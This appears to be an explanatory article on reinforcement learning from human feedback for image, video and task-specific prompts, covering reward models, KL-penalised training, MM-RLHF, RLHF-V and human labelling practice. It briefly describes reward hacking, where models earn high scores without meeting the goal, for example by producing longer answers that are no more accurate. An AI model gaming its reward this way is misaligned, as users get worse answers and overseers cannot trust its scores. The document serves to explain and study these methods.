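# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Multimodal and Task-Oriented Prompts

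## How the feedback loop works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced its best-known form, which was used to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to follow written requests. The method is practical because people can often say which of two answers is better, even when writing a good answer themselves would be slow or beyond them.

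Suppose someone photographs a shop receipt and asks, "What was the total?" The receipt shows a subtotal of $21.50, tax of $1.72 and a total of $23.22. The model produces two candidate answers, A ("The total was $23.22") and B ("The total was $21.50"). Answer B mistakenly gives the subtotal.

### From demonstrations to a score

The process starts with a base model trained on a very large body of data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can continue a text fluently, but nothing in its training makes it answer a question. For example, it may well follow "What was the total?" with three more questions about receipts.

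Supervised fine-tuning deals with that by training the model on prompts paired with human-written answers, so that it learns to answer in the expected form. For the receipt, a labeller (a person paid to write or judge outputs) writes "The total was $23.22", and training raises the probability of that text given the photo and the question. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this step and the later labelling, and their fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. Their model began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by prediction error on unseen examples, but they ran 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

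The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. Each resulting preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the labeller preferred. A labeller who checks the photo will pick A over B. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

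The third step turns those pairs into a reward model. A prompt and one answer go in, and a single number comes out. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a score. To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

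Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ, the logistic function, converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

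In this formula, the gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. If labellers picked A 99 times in 100, the gap would settle near 4.6 whether the error in B cost the user two dollars or two thousand. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model to train towards. A score of 1.2 on a receipt therefore can't be compared with a score of 1.2 on a poem.

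To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose choices they were trained on. The drop is modest, but all the labellers came through the same vendors and worked from the same instructions.

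### Training against the score

Labellers take no part in the last step, which uses the fine-tuned model, the finished reward model and a set of unlabelled prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The fine-tuned model writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the fine-tuned model makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updates need reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so the score can't be backpropagated through the written answer. The reward model normally gives one score for the whole answer.

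Left alone, this procedure would chase the score wherever it led, including into odd outputs on which the reward model had never seen a human judgement. The score is a proxy reward: it only approximates what people want. The standard objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

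In this formula, x is the prompt, y the output, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. E is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes much of the research on the method as the study of how best to use a "KL budget".

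The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). In the receipt example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. With β = 1, A's probability rises to about 64%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 83%, and with β = 0.1 B's probability falls almost to zero.

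If the reward model had scored the subtotal higher, a small β would have suppressed the correct answer just as strongly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that does not serve the goal. The formula also only re-weights outputs the reference model could already produce. An output with zero reference probability stays at zero, so a model that never reads the bottom line of a receipt gets little help. In a lecture on the subject, Lambert calls the target a "reward-tilted reference" and notes that the result depends on the penalty, which some recent training runs omit.

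Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible text. Three algorithms get round this in different ways.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot control and games, compares each reward with the estimate of a separate value model. It then clips the objective, so that an update gains nothing by pushing a probability beyond a set range, typically 20% either side of its old value.
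- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and measures each against the group's average.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the proposal of Rafailov and colleagues, turns the exact solution around so that the model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. It trains on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

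Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which used PPO, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, as with the receipt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of the original next-token training back in reversed most of the decline.

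### What images and specific tasks add

The description so far covers only text. A multimodal prompt combines text with images, video or audio. Every formula above still holds, with x now standing for both the photo and the question. In the most common design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the words.

When a prompt includes an image, the hard part of labelling is checking the answer against it. A labeller cannot judge "The total was $23.22" from the sentence alone, because answer B is just as fluent and plausible. They have to open the photo, find the right line and perhaps make out a faded digit. If they skip this, their label looks the same in the data as a careful one. The reward model has a similar problem, since it may learn regularities in the wording of winning answers and make little use of the picture. *Toward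 Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bottleneck in systems that take in several media and reply in text more to perception (tying words to what the image contains) than to composing the reply.

A task-oriented prompt sets a specific job with its own standard of success. The receipt question has one correct answer, a figure exact to the cent. A request to enter the same receipt in a spreadsheet succeeds if the columns add up, and a request for a funny caption to the photo has no right answer. One labelling instruction ("choose the better answer") has to cover all three. This was tolerable in the InstructGPT data, where 46% of prompts asked for free generation of text. The tasks most like the receipt question, answering questions from a supplied text and extracting information, together made up under 5%.

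The standard can shift even within a single team. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labellers also had to guess what an absent user had meant. The researchers acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

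### One run and a loop

In the single training run described so far, labellers judge answers once, the reward model stays fixed, and training stops. This run already contains a small cycle, because PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers from the model as it changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this on-policy learning and contrast it with learning from outputs that came from elsewhere, such as the fixed file of preference pairs that DPO usually uses. But within a single run, the fixed reward model scores the new answers without any person reviewing them.

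In a feedback loop, labellers judge the new model's outputs, those judgements train a new reward model, and that reward model is used to train the next model. Suppose the task is to read the total from a receipt. The first set of labels teaches the difference between the total and the subtotal. After training, the model seldom confuses them, but it still makes other errors, such as reading a smudged 3 as an 8 or giving the right total and adding a tip that nobody paid. The first reward model was trained on few or no comparisons involving these errors, and only new comparisons of the new model's own answers can supply them.

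Ouyang and colleagues noted that preference collection and reinforcement learning "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models. *DeepSeekMath* describes one version in which a reward model, rather than labellers, scores the outputs. At each iteration, the reward model trains further on samples from the current model, with 10% of older data mixed in to guard against forgetting. The current model then becomes the new reference model.

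Because each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the KL penalty applies only to movement within that round, and a loop can move the model far from the original in small steps. Suppose two rounds use the same scores for the receipt, with β = 1 both times. The first raises the probability of answer A from 40% to 64%. The second starts from 64% and raises it to 83%, the same result as a single run with β = 0.5. This accumulated movement improves the model where the scores are right, but it also compounds small errors in them.

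According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training by 2026, although their developers publish few details.

### Human preferences in 2026

Besides human comparisons, reward now comes from two other sources. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's figure with $23.22 and returns 1 or 0. An AI judge is another model that grades the answer, often against written criteria. The automatic check costs little to run and its result is hard to dispute, but someone must first supply the correct figure, and it can't grade the funny caption.

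Training has shifted considerably from human feedback towards automatic checks and AI graders. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training with verifiable rewards and added preference reward models towards the end, for general requests. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) still listed preference training as one of three main methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. He added that reinforcement learning now relies heavily on AI graders wherever no automatic check exists. He also showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the base-model stage grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. Much of that growth came from training that does not use human labellers.

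Human preferences remain in use, however. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document released with the model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. Experiments also suggest that reward models learned from preferences can produce gains that an automatic checker cannot. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models under one recipe while varying the prompts and the source of reward separately. On mathematics, reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched training with verifiable rewards. On open-ended requests, the reward model was necessary, and gains from a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts. The models mostly had four to eight billion parameters and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

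## Collecting human judgements on images, video and mixed prompts

When a prompt contains an image, the labeller has to check each answer against it, and every statement in an answer adds work. For example, a reply about a receipt might read, "This is from a café, lists four items and comes to $23.22." The labeller has to find the shop's name, count the items and read the total, then do the same for the rival answer. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image does not support, and fluent hallucinations are easy to miss.

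Video takes even longer to check, because the evidence may be on screen for only a second. To verify "she locks the door before she picks up the phone", a labeller has to watch the clip, find both moments and confirm their order. If the footage is blurred or poorly lit, the labeller may still be unable to tell.

### The MM-RLHF procedure

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe building a large set of human preferences on images and video. They started with more than 10 million samples, mostly from public datasets of questions about images, and cut these to about 30,000 queries.

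Questions with short answers made up 84% of the image pool, so instead of sampling purely at random, the team chose long-answer, short-answer and multiple-choice questions in a 4:5:1 ratio. A question counted as long-answer if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered it in more than 128 characters, which is a low threshold.

The researchers kept questions with identical wording, because "What was the total?" is a different question when asked about a different receipt. Instead, they varied the sample by kind of image. They used CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, to sort the images into 100 clusters by similarity, then drew at random from each cluster. They represented each video by its first frame, so two videos that open on the same room and then diverge would be treated as similar. The method also ignored resolution, and the sample included few very detailed images. They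 think this is why their trained models gained little on high-resolution tests.

The final set had 9,575 long-answer image questions, 12,063 short-answer ones, 2,125 multiple-choice questions, 4,235 video queries and 1,999 queries about safety. Four strong models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied answers to the image and safety queries, and three supplied answers for video. Because strong models make fewer gross errors, labellers had to distinguish between answers that differ in small details.

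Over 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight specialists in multimodal research checked their work. A web page showed each annotator the image or video, the question, every model's answer and the scoring criteria. The annotator rated each answer on three five-level scales.

| Criterion | What the labeller checks | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether objects, their features and their relationships match the image | Major errors, or objects that are not there | Exceptional precision, with useful extra detail |
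| Helpfulness | Whether the answer follows the request and helps the user understand the image or task | Irrelevant to the prompt | Rich insight that greatly improves understanding |
| Ethics | Safety, privacy, fairness and suitable warnings, for example about medical images | Severely inappropriate content | Full compliance on every count |

The faithfulness scale is meant to measure accuracy, but the wording of its top level gives some credit for length. A labeller who follows the scale literally would rate "The total was $23.22" at the fourth level, because it is completely accurate but contains no extra detail. An answer that also lists the tax could reach the fifth.

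The labeller notes a brief reason for each score, then ranks all the answers by overall quality and explains the ranking. The guidelines require labellers to consider every criterion but include no formula for combining them, so labellers may disagree about whether an answer with a privacy lapse should rank below one with a misread digit.

Ties need special treatment because preference training relies on differences between answers. If a prompt asks for the total on a receipt and every model gives the subtotal, the labeller writes the correct total, which becomes the preferred answer. Otherwise, questions that every model gets wrong would contribute no correct answer to learn from. If all the answers are equally good, the labeller writes a bad one, by choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice question or adding false details to a longer text. However, a labeller in a hurry might write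 an obviously wrong total, such as "$500", and a model could learn to reject such mistakes without getting any better at telling a total from a subtotal.

Each ranking then yields up to six pairs for an image query and up to three for a video query. If every model answered every query, the original answers could have produced about 167,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report more than 120,000. They used only pairs whose answers had different ranks, so ties probably explain much of the gap.

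Each long-answer image question took more than 8 minutes on average. At that rate, the 9,575 questions of this type needed nearly 1,300 hours, not counting rework on samples that failed the quality checks. Besides looking at the image, the labeller reads four answers, gives twelve scores and writes out reasons, which would be slow for text too. Just choosing between two answers would take far less time but leave no record of whether the labeller had examined the image.

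### Correcting the wrong words

A ranking applies to an entire answer, even when only a few words are wrong. Suppose two answers describe a receipt that lists three items. One gives the correct total but invents a fourth item, while the other lists the items correctly but gives the wrong total. A labeller can prefer either. Whichever they choose, training makes an answer that contains an error more likely, and the label doesn't show where the error is.

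Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *RLHF-V* by having labellers rewrite only the segments of a model's answer that the image contradicted. In the receipt example, a labeller would change "$21.50" to "$23.22". The original and corrected answers form a preference pair, and since they differ only at the corrected words, the training signal falls on those words.

The method cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8% using about 1,400 annotated samples. It outperformed the earlier LLaVA-RLHF, which used about 10,000 human-labelled comparisons. The two projects also differed in their starting models and training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the corrections, but it does show that a small number of precise labels can substantially reduce hallucination.

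Correction suits factual errors, where a labeller can point to the wrong words and supply the right ones. It works poorly for answers that are accurate but rambling, evasive or pitched at the wrong reader, because the labeller would have to rewrite most of the text. A ranking can capture those faults without a rewrite. MM-RLHF's tie-breaking method has some of the precision of correction, since a good long answer and its spoiled copy may also differ in only a few words. But RLHF-V's labellers repaired mistakes that a model had actually made, so its pairs are more relevant to the behaviour that training is supposed to change.

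### Judging a conversation that mixes text and images

Both projects collected labels on single answers, and MM-RLHF split its multi-turn source conversations into separate exchanges. But people often work out what they want during the conversation. Someone might ask for a drawing of a vase, look at the result, and then ask for the vase to stand further left and catch more light. A labeller needs to have seen the first picture to judge the second.

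For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected preferences on conversations in which both sides can mix text and images. They wrote or adapted 15,604 opening questions, and AI agents extended each one into a branching conversation. At each turn, the agents proposed ten follow-up questions and usually kept one to three, then sampled more than ten answers to each of those and usually kept two to four. Tools generated, edited or looked up the images. After filtering, about 52,600 conversations remained, with an average of 5.33 images each, and 42% had five or more turns.

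Crowd workers rated individual turns, then whole conversations. They judged each turn on text quality, image quality, whether the text and images matched, and whether the reply fitted what came before. They judged each conversation on completeness, awareness of context, consistency between images and text, consistency of style, and whether the assistant had recognised the crucial steps. They also wrote critiques and suggested improvements. This process produced 32,459 sets of human annotations.

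Judgements of single turns can differ from judgements of the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues found conversations in which each reply looked plausible and scored well, but the exchange as a whole strayed from the user's purpose and left out important steps. A labeller who sees one turn at a time would miss this. However, models trained to predict turn-level judgements captured human preferences better than models trained directly on verdicts for whole conversations. A single verdict on a ten-minute exchange gives little information about which reply led to it.

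Ratings of image quality and of the match between image and text were strongly correlated, at up to 0.81. The researchers take this to mean that people need to see each medium clearly before they can judge how the two fit together. The correlation alone can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that labellers are biased and rate the match more generously when the picture is attractive.

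The conversations are also partly artificial, because models played both the user and the assistant. Human raters judged these exchanges only afterwards, so the labels can't show how a person who really wanted the vase would have changed their mind.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Human labelling takes more than 8 minutes per question, which makes it hard to scale, and labels on a model's answers become less relevant as training changes the model. An AI labeller can grade new answers in bulk at low cost, but one that misreads images may also misjudge other models' readings of them.

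*RLAIF-V* (2024), a follow-up to RLHF-V by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, simplifies the judging model's task. The model in training writes several responses to the same prompt. Another model breaks each response into separate claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the receipt show a total of $23.22?" An openly available model answers each question by looking at the image, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Checking one claim is easier than comparing two paragraphs, so the judge need not be stronger than the model it grades.

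With this procedure, a 7-billion-parameter model mentioned objects that were not in the picture about 80% less often. A 12-billion-parameter model also improved when it served as its own judge. The gains are large, but they concern a fault that yes-or-no questions describe well. Such questions can miss other faults, such as an answer that omits what the user asked about.

Zhang and colleagues considered but rejected AI labels for MM-RLHF. They argue that the differences between good answers about images are often too fine for models to detect, and that models explain their rankings poorly. They illustrate this with defective questions. In one geometry problem, the figure didn't contain enough information to find the requested length. Two models attempted it anyway, and GPT-4o, as the judge, ranked one of these wrong attempts first. The human annotators recognised that the problem had no solution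 and said so in their ranking. In another example, the answer options conflicted with the question. GPT-4o chose a best answer and gave a plausible reason, while the humans rejected every answer and wrote a better one.

These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of judge fails. The researchers also report that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing answers. But they built their test set of 170 pairs from their own annotators' rankings, so any disagreement with those annotators counted as an error by the model. The team still used GPT-4o to expand the annotators' accurate but terse reasons into fuller critiques for training a reward model, with instructions to add nothing new. For future work, the researchers propose that a trained reward model share the labelling with people.

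Chen and colleagues had several leading models score the conversations in InterMT and found that the models agreed with humans about 60% of the time on single turns, and markedly less on whole conversations. They advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback has proved reliable. People also disagree with each other. The labellers who ranked InstructGPT's text answers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. That was a different task with a different measure, but it suggests that the realistic ceiling for agreement between models and humans is well below 100%.

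Both verdicts also rest on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the measured gaps are a poor guide to what an AI judge can do in late 2026. The defective geometry problem points to a more lasting difficulty, which is that a judge will tend to reward habits it shares with the models it grades, such as always attempting an answer.

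### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Research datasets mostly use questions that somebody collected or wrote for the purpose, but developers of commercial products can use what their users actually ask. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The article draws on internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them. Early in 2025, Nieman Lab had already described a freelancer on the platform Outlier who rated anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT against a list of criteria. Most projects paid her $17 to $20 an hour.

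Project Lily contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies. The written summary records the contractor's guess about the user's intention, which ordinary comparisons leave hidden. If a contractor reads a request for sympathy as a request for advice, a colleague can see the mistake and discount the rating. The documents show contractors steering ChatGPT away from describing itself as human-like and from sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

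Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which may include earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person lives. Cox found prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret, which suggests they did not expect a person to read it. OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Their guide requires contractors to escalate any they find.

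404 Media also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the company did not answer before publication and pointed to a help page afterwards. An OpenAI help page, as it stood in early December 2026, discloses that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out, and advises against entering sensitive information. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains training on conversations and how to opt out without mentioning human readers. Someone who read only that page could agree to training without realising that a contractor might read the chat.

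The help page lists images and files among the content that OpenAI may use. Pictures pose a particular privacy problem because people photograph more than they mean to share. A snapshot of a receipt may include a cardholder's name, part of a card number or a face reflected in the counter, and searching the typed text would not find these. Blurring them protects the user but can remove detail a labeller needs to judge the answer.

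Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about privacy and let third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. On that reading, hiding usernames from contractors would not by itself remove the duty to inform users. Anthropic confirmed that it also reviews chats from users who have switched the relevant setting on, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

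A second 404 Media investigation, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), concerned label quality. Contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, described colleagues being fired for having AI do their work. One contractor admitted to doing this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Contractors who review others' work may not use AI in any form, including grammar checkers and translation. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught, but nobody has published a rate.

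To catch labellers who use chatbots, supervisors look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which they are told is unreliable. Repeated words and telltale punctuation appear only in written critiques, so if a labeller let a chatbot choose between two answers, speed would be almost the only clue.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley-Terry formula partly supports that doubt. Suppose careful labellers prefer the correct receipt total 99% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6. If 10% of labels are random, the preference rate falls to about 94% and the gap to 2.8. If those 10% are deliberately reversed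 instead, the rate falls to 89% and the gap to 2.1. The correct answer still scores higher in both cases, but close comparisons need more labels to establish the right order.

Labels secretly produced by AI can do another kind of damage, because labellers may all repeat the same errors. If a popular chatbot reads a smudged 3 as an 8, every labeller who consults it will approve the same wrong total, and adding more of these labels reinforces the mistake. In a project like RLAIF-V, developers know which model produced the labels and can test it for blind spots. But when contractors conceal their use of AI, the developer records the chatbot's answers as human judgements.

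## Reward models that judge answers about images

Once labellers have compared enough answers, developers train a reward model on the labellers' choices. For prompts with images, they usually build it from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. Some of these reward models output only a score, some write a critique before scoring, and some compare two answers in writing and name the better one.

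### A single score

The simplest design is the one used for text, in which the model's last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number. The photo, the question and one answer go in together. The training loss is also the same, with x standing for the photo and question, y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The formula works the same way whether the gap between the scores comes from details in the photo or from wording that preferred answers happen to share.

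Scoring takes little compute because the model processes each answer once and generates no text. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a way to score N answers in a single pass, which is up to N times as fast as scoring them separately. Its four-billion-parameter model had the highest average score among open models on six multimodal tests. But developers can't tell from a score alone whether an answer lost points for a wrong total or a clumsy sentence.

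### LLaVA-RLHF

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues built what they describe as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. They started from LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to the open language model Vicuna. GPT-4 had written LLaVA's training dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images, so some dialogues described things the images didn't show. The team first fine-tuned LLaVA on data that included about 120,000 human-annotated examples.

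They then collected 10,000 human preferences for about $3,000. They asked crowd workers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two answers tied. They trained a single reward model on these choices, so its score had to reflect both honesty and helpfulness.

The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it had the same weaknesses in reading images. In early runs, it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Collecting new labels would have been expensive, and the researchers had no guarantee that more labels would fix the problem.

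The reward model had text to check answers against. Many of the photos came from COCO, a public collection in which each image has five captions. The reward model received all five along with the photo, question and answer, both in its own training and when it scored new answers. For some multiple-choice questions, it received written explanations of the correct answer. The model that produced the answers never received this extra text, so the finished system could work on photos without captions.

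Two simple rules adjusted the score. One penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer, such as "yes" or option C. The other penalized longer answers more heavily, because they tended to contain more hallucinations. PPO training then used about 72,000 prompts.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in both RLHF runs:

| Version | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (avoiding hallucination) |
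|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| After extra fine-tuning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| After ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| After RLHF with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the general score by seven points but left the hallucination score unchanged, even though the crowd workers had prioritized avoiding hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers that earned more reward without being more accurate. The full method improved both scores, but it added captions, known answers and penalties at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the captions contributed.

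GPT-4 graded both tests. On LLaVA-Bench, a score of 100 would match a text-only GPT-4. The team chose the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench because the original LLaVA hallucinated when answering them. GPT-4 couldn't process the images, so it relied on a list of the objects in each one and a human-written answer. In 94% of the cases checked, it agreed with people about whether an answer contained a hallucination. The researchers warn that short or evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench.

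One of the LLaVA-RLHF researchers' own examples shows how hard it was to prevent unsupported details. A photo shows a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas, and the reference answer infers only that the place is an airport in Houston. LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was George Bush Intercontinental Airport and that the sign gave this name. The researchers present this answer as more helpful than the earlier models' shorter ones, but the sign doesn't support the extra detail.

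Later work has replaced most parts of this method. RLHF-V reduced hallucination further with far fewer human labels. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on data like LLaVA-RLHF's, which is mostly natural photos and conversations, gave poor guidance on mathematics and charts. Newer projects therefore use more varied data, and many have the reward model write something before it judges an answer.

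### A critique before the score

Labellers for MM-RLHF wrote down reasons for their scores and rankings, which the single-score loss ignores. Zhang and colleagues used these reasons to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model with two output layers. One writes a critique, such as "The answer gives the subtotal instead of the total", and the other reads the critique along with the prompt and answer and produces a score. The training loss is the sum of two parts:

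critique loss = −Σ log π(c_t | c_<t, x, y)

score loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l))

In the first formula, c_t is the next token of the target critique and c_<t is the text before it, so this is ordinary next-token training. The second is the single-score loss with a critique added to each input. The scoring layer trains on critiques based on the labellers' notes, but in use it receives the model's own critiques, including any mistakes.

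The researchers tested several versions of the model on 170 pairs of answers from their own data. The version trained to score without critiques identified the preferred answer in 75% of pairs. Training on the labellers' brief reasons raised this to 79%, and training on the fuller versions written by GPT-4o raised it to 85%. A stricter measure counts a prompt as correct only if the model orders every pair of answers to it correctly. The three versions scored 50%, 57% and 67% on this measure.

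The benefit depended on the kind of answer. With expanded critiques, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers and from 70% to 92% on video, but fell from 79% to 71% on short answers. A critique may add little when the answer is as short as "$23.22". These figures are rough because the test drew only ten prompts from each category.

When the model received the labellers' critiques at test time instead of writing its own, it ordered every pair correctly for 87% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that critique quality is pivotal. Better critiques would probably help less than this result suggests, because a critique by the person who ranked the answers can largely reveal the ranking.

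This design is slower than one that outputs only a score, because the model has to write a paragraph about each answer. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores lowered accuracy, because an occasional critique was wrong.

The model did much worse on outside data. On its own test it scored 85% to GPT-4o's 74%, but on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 comparisons about images, it averaged 51% to GPT-4o's 62%. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports almost 69% on that benchmark for IXC-2.5-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. This shows that critiques can't make up for a poor match between training data and test, but not that they hurt, because the models learned from different data.

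### A judge that compares answers in writing

A generative judge keeps the original last layer. Its prompt contains the photo, the question and both answers, and it writes "A" or "B". Developers can also state the criteria in the prompt. If l is the letter the labeller chose, the basic training loss is:

loss = −log π(l | x, y_A, y_B)

*BaseReward* (2025), which compared all three designs on the same data, found that one general-purpose model judged answers about images reasonably well without special training and noticeably better after it.

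Recent judges also write out their reasoning before giving the letter. Reinforcement learning can train this without examples of good reasoning. The judge writes an explanation and a verdict, then earns one point if the verdict matches the labeller's choice and another if the output has the right format. The objective is:

maximise E[r_accuracy + r_format] − β · KL(π ‖ π_old)

Here π_old is the judge before the update. The labeller's choice is treated as the correct answer, so a program can calculate the reward, as it can for a mathematics problem. The program checks only the verdict, so a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time, and one that picked the right total for a bad reason would get the same reward as one that found it on the receipt.

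This training needs many labelled comparisons, and comparisons about images are scarce. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addressed the shortage by training the judge mostly on text.

1. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on 40,000 text comparisons with written explanations, then applied reinforcement learning to 400,000 more, using only the preference labels. The image encoder stayed frozen.
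2. They continued with 20,000 comparisons about images and videos, but replaced each picture or clip with a caption written by GPT-5. The judge then learned to work from the picture itself. It first produced several explanations from the caption, and a majority vote fixed the verdict. From the explanations that agreed with this verdict, the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence. They then trained the judge to write both the caption and that explanation when given only the visual input.
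3. They finished with reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons that included the actual images and videos.

The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench and on Multimodal RewardBench, which is larger and broader, with 4,711 comparisons according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). The first three judges were trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same multimodal preferences.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
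|---|---|---|
| Single score | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Generative | 66.6% | 76.2% |
| MSRL | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| MM-RLHF's critique model | 51.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted as a judge | 73.4% | 91.1% |

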